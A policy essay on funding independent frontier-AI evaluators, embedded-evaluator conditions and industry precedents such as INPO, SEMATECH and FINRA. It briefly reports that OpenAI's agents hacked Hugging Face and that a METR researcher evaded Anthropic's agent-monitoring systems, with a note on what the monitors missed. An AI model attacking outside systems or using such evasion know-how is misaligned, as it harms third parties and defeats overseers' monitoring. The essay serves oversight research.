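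Anthropic's first embedded evaluator has a conflict of interest like the one that compromised Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its safety work from the inside. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies didn't address the conflict in their press releases. There is no evidence that Accenture has softened any finding. After Enron, Congress banned accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but American law has no equivalent rule for AI evaluators.

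### Taking the choice away from developers

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate evaluators between companies. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel. If five developers each paid $30 million a year, the fund would collect over twelve times as much each year as the AI Safety Fund has raised in total.

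Developers can benefit from a voluntary fund without contributing to it. The fund also gives evaluators a conflict of interest with the whole industry instead of with one company. If developers controlled the fund's board, they could pick evaluators who were lenient with all of them.

A compulsory levy would solve the first problem. Listed companies in the United States already pay one to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect auditors. Brundage suggests an equivalent body for AI, with salaries high enough to attract experts and the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. But the accounting board doesn't assign auditors, so companies still choose their own.

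Some evidence suggests that assigning auditors works. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own environmental auditors. For some of the factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone contributed.

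The same scheme would be harder to run for frontier AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure the same pollutants, but Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world. Perhaps two or three of them could test a model's ability to design a virus. A third party could still choose between them, and could at least stop a developer from dropping one that had criticised it.

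### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have tested a finished model without seeing the developer's live internal systems, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

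1. Evaluators control what they write and disclose any conflicts. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each developer takes several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers can request redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
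4. Developers don't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators can rely on their funding even after publishing some.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

Many of the signatories lead organisations that developers might bring in, so they have an interest in the idea. But some of them would lose business under the conditions. The letter doesn't forbid developers from paying evaluators, so it is compatible with both Apollo's approach and METR's. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to break the first condition.

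On 16 November, OpenAI announced Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

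This goes well beyond testing a finished model. Having four evaluators fits the second condition, but their access falls short of the fifth. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with others. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

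Apollo's case suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power. On 29 September Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing needs the same access an employee has, because tests on the final version of a model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. Seven weeks later it agreed to less access than that. Agreeing was probably still right, since refusing would have left outsiders knowing even less about OpenAI's models.

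The terms of publication are better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them from Apollo's announcement. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing.

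### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings in these reports. Of these, 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that could indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

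The researchers judged 179 of the findings to be significant risks. For 154 of those, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did little better. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case of binding action.

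Companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the serious findings, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts the same as one that did nothing. Security can be a good reason to keep a fix quiet. Casper had already taken a position on outside evaluation by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, although anyone can check the strict definition.

When a company fixes a flaw quietly, the evaluator can't check whether the fix worked, and other developers learn as little as they do from the British institute's private reports. Casper and his colleagues recommend that companies have formal duties to respond, fix the problem and let someone verify the fix, like those in the drug, energy and transport industries.

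### Rules that create paying customers

Illinois's SB 315, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and pay a third party to audit their compliance with the law every year. This should bring auditors steady work, but a compliance audit needn't include any new tests of a model, and a developer could pass by fully following a weak framework. Kokotajlo wants laws that require the evaluations themselves and specify how extensive they must be.

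The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for independent assessment in some situations, but developers choose whether to sign it. In 2025, California legislators tried to improve the supply of auditors by introducing AB 1405, a bill that provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register could help buyers avoid bad auditors, but it doesn't require anyone to buy an audit.

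Legal rewards are another way to create demand. Fathom proposes that governments set safety goals and let accredited private organisations verify whether products meet them. A company that passed would have an advantage in court, such as a presumption that it had complied with the law. Developers might then seek audits without being required to, but they would want the verifier most likely to pass them. The arrangement would therefore depend on someone withdrawing accreditation from overly lenient verifiers.

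The White House accord of 29 September 2026 created demand for independent evaluation. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. CNA (2026) reports that, under a timetable the companies agreed on 3 December, each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day.

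So the companies will hire auditors before they settle the minimum standards that the auditors will presumably use. Each company also picks its own auditor, the arrangement that failed at Enron. The accord may still help evaluators by giving them several large customers, since an evaluator with many clients has less to lose from offending one.

None of these purchases automatically produces a public good. If an auditor reports only to its client, the client learns about its weaknesses and perhaps gets a certificate to show customers. Other developers learn almost nothing from the certificate. The auditor will take its general skills to the next client, but a confidentiality agreement can stop it from sharing the specific flaws it found.

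METR's Frontier Risk Report is an example of what publication adds. Donors paid for it, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their best internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled its systems for monitoring AI agents. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find the same trick very hard. Any developer can use that result to decide what its own monitors should read. METR also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at scale, which at least one government unit uses.

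A paid auditor could publish work of the same kind if its contract allowed it, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI do. The buyer has to agree to publication before it knows the results, because a company that has already seen an embarrassing report has a strong reason to keep it private. None of the dates the White House announced in December is for publishing an auditor's findings.

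## How have rivals in other industries paid for shared safety work?

Firms in other industries have shared the cost of safety work without one dominant firm paying for it. In an early example, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. TÜV organisations now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices.

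Four American organisations are better documented. Nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after an accident in 1979. Chip makers formed SEMATECH in 1987 for joint research, though on manufacturing rather than safety. Technology firms created the Core Infrastructure Initiative in 2014 to pay for neglected security software. FINRA regulates stockbrokers, and AI developers cite it as the model for their planned standards authority.

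| | INPO | SEMATECH | Core Infrastructure Initiative | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How unequal were the firms? | Many utilities, none with most of the reactors | Several giants and some much smaller firms | Very unequal, with several giants | Very unequal, from small brokers to Wall Street banks |
| What set the effort off? | The Three Mile Island accident | Japanese competition | The Heartbleed security flaw | Reforms after the 1929 crash |
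| Who paid? | Members | Members and the US government, about half each | Members, in equal shares | Members, largely in line with their business |
| Could members keep outsiders out? | Yes | Partly, and less over time | No | The law requires most brokers to join |
| What happened to firms that stayed out or broke the rules? | Trouble with insurers, pressure on managers | Later access to new equipment | Nothing | Fines and other penalties |

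### Nuclear operators who shared the cost of accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The accident therefore hurt even utilities that had run their own plants well. In April, eight senior utility executives formed a committee to direct the industry's response, according to a National Academies volume. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended a safety organisation (Claims Journal, 2010), and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December.

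The utilities could cooperate more easily than AI developers can. In 1979 most of them had a local monopoly, so a utility that helped a neighbour run its reactor safely lost no customers. Some later became competitors but kept cooperating. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how a reactor expert from Exelon spent a week advising staff at River Bend, a plant owned by its competitor Entergy.

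INPO evaluates each American plant every two years, with experts from other utilities on its teams. It shares lessons among its members but keeps its reports confidential, so its work is mostly a club good. After a bad evaluation, INPO can take a problem as far as the company's board, executives may lose their jobs, and the pressure can lead to a shutdown, according to a presentation from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, but it gained authority after senior executives reviewed it.

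Insurance helps explain why utilities put up with this. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, each plant has its own policy, and if an accident's damage exceeds that cover, every reactor owner must contribute. American Nuclear Insurers dates this second layer of cover to before Three Mile Island. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that it made utilities one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. Camacho (2026) reports more cautiously, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. The German boiler association also combined inspection with insurance, which gives the insurer a reason to look for faults before they cause an explosion.

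Utilities also had to worry about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has legal power over every plant and was likely to make its rules stricter if the industry did nothing. The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's work also saves its members money. Recovering from an emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive. MIT researchers who modelled INPO's effects in 1998 found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The same work therefore made plants both safer and cheaper to run, which gave utilities a stronger commercial motive than most AI safety tests offer developers.

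Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and Camacho notes that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since 1979. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the 1979 accident also changed government regulation, as an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee thirty years later. Some of the praise for INPO comes from people with ties to it. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) recommends INPO as a model for AI, but its writer sits on INPO's advisory board.

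Newcomers have been harder to recruit. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have less to lose from an accident elsewhere and haven't seen the savings. A successful private body can also give a government a reason to do less itself. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

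### Chip makers and the Defense Department

Fourteen American chip makers, including IBM, Intel and Motorola, founded SEMATECH after Japanese firms had taken much of their market. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, so a firm with $50 million in sales paid 2% and one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. The Defense Department could match members' payments up to $100 million a year, and it supplied just under half of the budget of about $200 million. Member companies lent more than half of the 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months.

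SEMATECH at first restricted who could benefit. It turned down the American subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi, and equipment makers that developed a product with its help couldn't sell that product to non-members for a year. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the ban in late 1991. Members kept an option to get new equipment six to nine months early.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two accounts of what SEMATECH did for its members. If it committed them to pay for research that also helps other firms, their total research spending should have risen. If it let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone, their spending should have fallen.

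Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at SEMATECH members and non-members, using data on 71 firms from 1970 to 1993. They controlled for each firm's age, lasting differences between firms, and good and bad years for the industry. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in that share. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they estimated that members spent about $300 million a year less on research than they would have without SEMATECH, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

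Their explanation uses a simple formula for a member's effective research, RE:

RE = RI + (1 + λ) × θ × RS

RI is what a member spends on its own research, RS is what all members together pay into SEMATECH, and λ is how many dollars the government adds for each dollar they pay. The factor θ is how many dollars of a member's own research one dollar of shared research can replace. If 14 equal members each pay in 1% of sales and the government matches it dollar for dollar, the shared work can replace research worth 28θ% of each member's sales. A member that keeps its effective research constant can cut its own spending by that amount, saving 28θ − 1 percent of sales after dues.

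A saving of 1.4% implies that θ was about 0.086. A dollar of shared research therefore replaced less than nine cents of research at any one member, but all 14 could use it, so it replaced about $1.20 in total. Without the government's money, the saving would have been 14θ − 1, or only 0.2% of sales. This calculation is rough because the members were far from equal, but it suggests that sharing alone was barely worthwhile and that the subsidy made it attractive.

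Irwin and Klenow argue that if sharing saves money, firms should be willing to do it without public help. In 1994, SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on the Defense Department's subsidy by 1997, which fits their view. But SEMATECH may still have needed the subsidy to get started.

The estimate is uncertain. The data covered only six of the 14 founders, firms chose whether to join, and the method can't detect any change that SEMATECH caused at non-members. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 about their research budgets, but only five answered, with three reporting no effect and two a reduction. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, since seven of the eight main estimates were more than two and a half times their standard errors, the usual measure of how much chance could have affected them. It is less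 clear what the fall in research spending means. Irwin and Klenow interpret it as less duplication, but their productivity figures were too erratic to show whether members got as much from the smaller budgets.

Less duplication would have drawbacks as well as benefits for AI developers. Two teams that test the same model separately can catch each other's mistakes, whereas two chip makers gain nothing by solving the same manufacturing problem twice.

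Three members had left SEMATECH by early 1993. Members could leave without penalty after giving two years' notice. LSI Logic and Micron announced their departure in January 1992, soon after SEMATECH stopped withholding equipment from outsiders. The timing is consistent with free riding, but the firms that left said they did so because SEMATECH had shifted from developing manufacturing processes to funding equipment companies. SEMATECH spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on that funding in 1991, up from under $30 million in 1989.

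### Software that everybody used and almost nobody funded

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could expose private data. About two-thirds of websites relied on OpenSSL, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Major tech companies back 'Heartbleed' prevention measure*. Its volunteer developers had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

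Within three weeks, 12 technology companies had each promised $100,000 a year for three years, Dark Reading's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open Source Security* reported. They ranged from Google, Microsoft and Amazon to much smaller firms such as Rackspace. The non-profit Linux Foundation collected the money in a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. It gave the first grants to OpenSSL and two other widely used projects (The Linux Foundation, 2014). By the end of May, more companies had joined and the total had reached $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014).

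This case fits poorly with both Olson's theory and hegemonic stability theory. One company's pledge was 50 times what OpenSSL had been getting, and a secure OpenSSL was surely worth more than $100,000 a year to Google or Amazon. Under either theory, each company should have paid for it alone, yet OpenSSL stayed underfunded until the flaw became public. The most likely explanation is that the people who controlled the budgets didn't know how little money the project had. In a report that MacSurfer carried, Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said that most companies agreed almost before he had finished asking, and that "we should have done this three years ago".

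Companies also kept joining after the fund had enough for its first projects. If only the smallest viable coalition had formed, they would have stayed out and used the improved software for free. Publicity probably mattered more to them than the effect of one more contribution, and $100,000 is a small price for a large company to pay to appear responsible. Emily Ratliff, whom the foundation later hired to work on the initiative, called the security of open-source software "a bigger problem than any one company can tackle". That may be true of all such software, but the contributions here were too small to show much about whether rivals would split a bill large enough to hurt them.

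AI developers depend on some shared tools in a similar way. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, has government support, but a less prominent tool could be underfunded for years before anyone noticed.

### Brokers who have to belong

FINRA is far bigger than the other three. FINRA (2026) expected operating revenue of $1,623 million for the year, more than 500 times what the Frontier Model Forum received in 2025. It also has much more to do, since it oversaw 639,723 registered representatives at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* (2026).

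Brokerage firms fund their own regulator, FINRA. Its *Financial Reports and Policies* states that FINRA operates on members' fees and takes no money from taxpayers. Fees rise with a firm's trading and income, so large firms pay more without negotiation. Because membership is compulsory, firms have little opportunity to free ride.

FINRA can also fine firms and individuals. Its budget assumes that it will collect no fines, and staff pay doesn't depend on them, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. This removes one reason to punish firms unfairly, but it doesn't ensure that FINRA punishes them enough. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that FINRA brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down 22% from 552 the year before. The drop could reflect better behaviour or weaker enforcement.

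The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, and members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that even such a majority can drift from public priorities as its members acquire conflicts of interest. It recommends that developers pay for an AI body's shared testing tools, but that only money from outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as safe.

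FINRA therefore shows what comparable rivals can fund when a government makes them, but not what they would do voluntarily. In hegemonic stability theory, the state would be the coercive leader, with the firms paying. A body that borrowed FINRA's name and fee structure but not its legal powers would be more like SEMATECH, which members could leave. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation in AI but argues, from the record of finance, that it can't replace public oversight.

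### What AI developers lack

No single firm dominated any of the four organisations, and there is no sign that a leader paid more than its share. SEMATECH's largest members could pay a smaller share of their sales than the rest, and the largest companies in the Core Infrastructure Initiative paid no more than Rackspace, a smaller member. This counts against the prediction that shared work depends on a generous leader. But most of the organisations had outside help from insurers, a regulator, a law or a large subsidy, and the only one without such help needed very little money.

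These four cases are too few to establish a rule, and all are American. They are well known partly because the cooperation got started, while rivals who discussed cooperating and gave up leave few records. The four cases' success is also hard to separate from other changes at the time.

Most of these efforts followed a shock. AI had one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and several developers have since reported incidents of their own. The utilities' motive of protecting themselves from one another's mistakes should therefore apply to developers too. But even with this motive, the utilities relied on confidential inspections that had real consequences for managers, and developers have not agreed to anything as strict.

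Most importantly, the AI industry lacks an insurer or regulator that can make it expensive for developers to stay out of shared safety work. No law makes AI developers pay for each other's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor owners. Insurers could charge less to developers that submit to good outside tests, but Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI could cause losses worldwide at once, which are much harder to insure than a car crash. They think clear liability laws would have to come first. Without such laws, developers have less reason to buy insurance, and insurers have less power over them.

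Regulators can do a little more. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The larger penalty is less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue. The penalties are for breaking the law, so a developer that obeys it can ignore any industry body without being fined.

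Developers have faced few consequences so far for refusing to join voluntary schemes. Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026, agreeing to some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, which reported that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

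Developers have reason to fear the American government, so the Los Angeles Times article goes too far in arguing that the government can no longer credibly threaten AI companies with tougher rules. TechCentral links the industry's support for a standards body in July 2026 to the sudden shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 a month earlier, which showed that the government could shut down a leading model overnight. But a threat works best when companies know how to avoid it, and nothing suggests that paying for shared tests would have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown.

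Two proposals would come closer to the nuclear arrangement. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill under which registered outside evaluators would regularly review every large developer. The government could ask a judge to block a model, but only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. Australia announced in November that it would create a regulator, with "significant penalties" for frontier developers that refuse independent evaluation or break other safety rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law or said which companies it would cover.

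If either became law, developers would need evaluations that a regulator accepts, and a shared body might be the cheapest way to get them. The NRC already relies on INPO's evaluations for some of the required training of plant staff.
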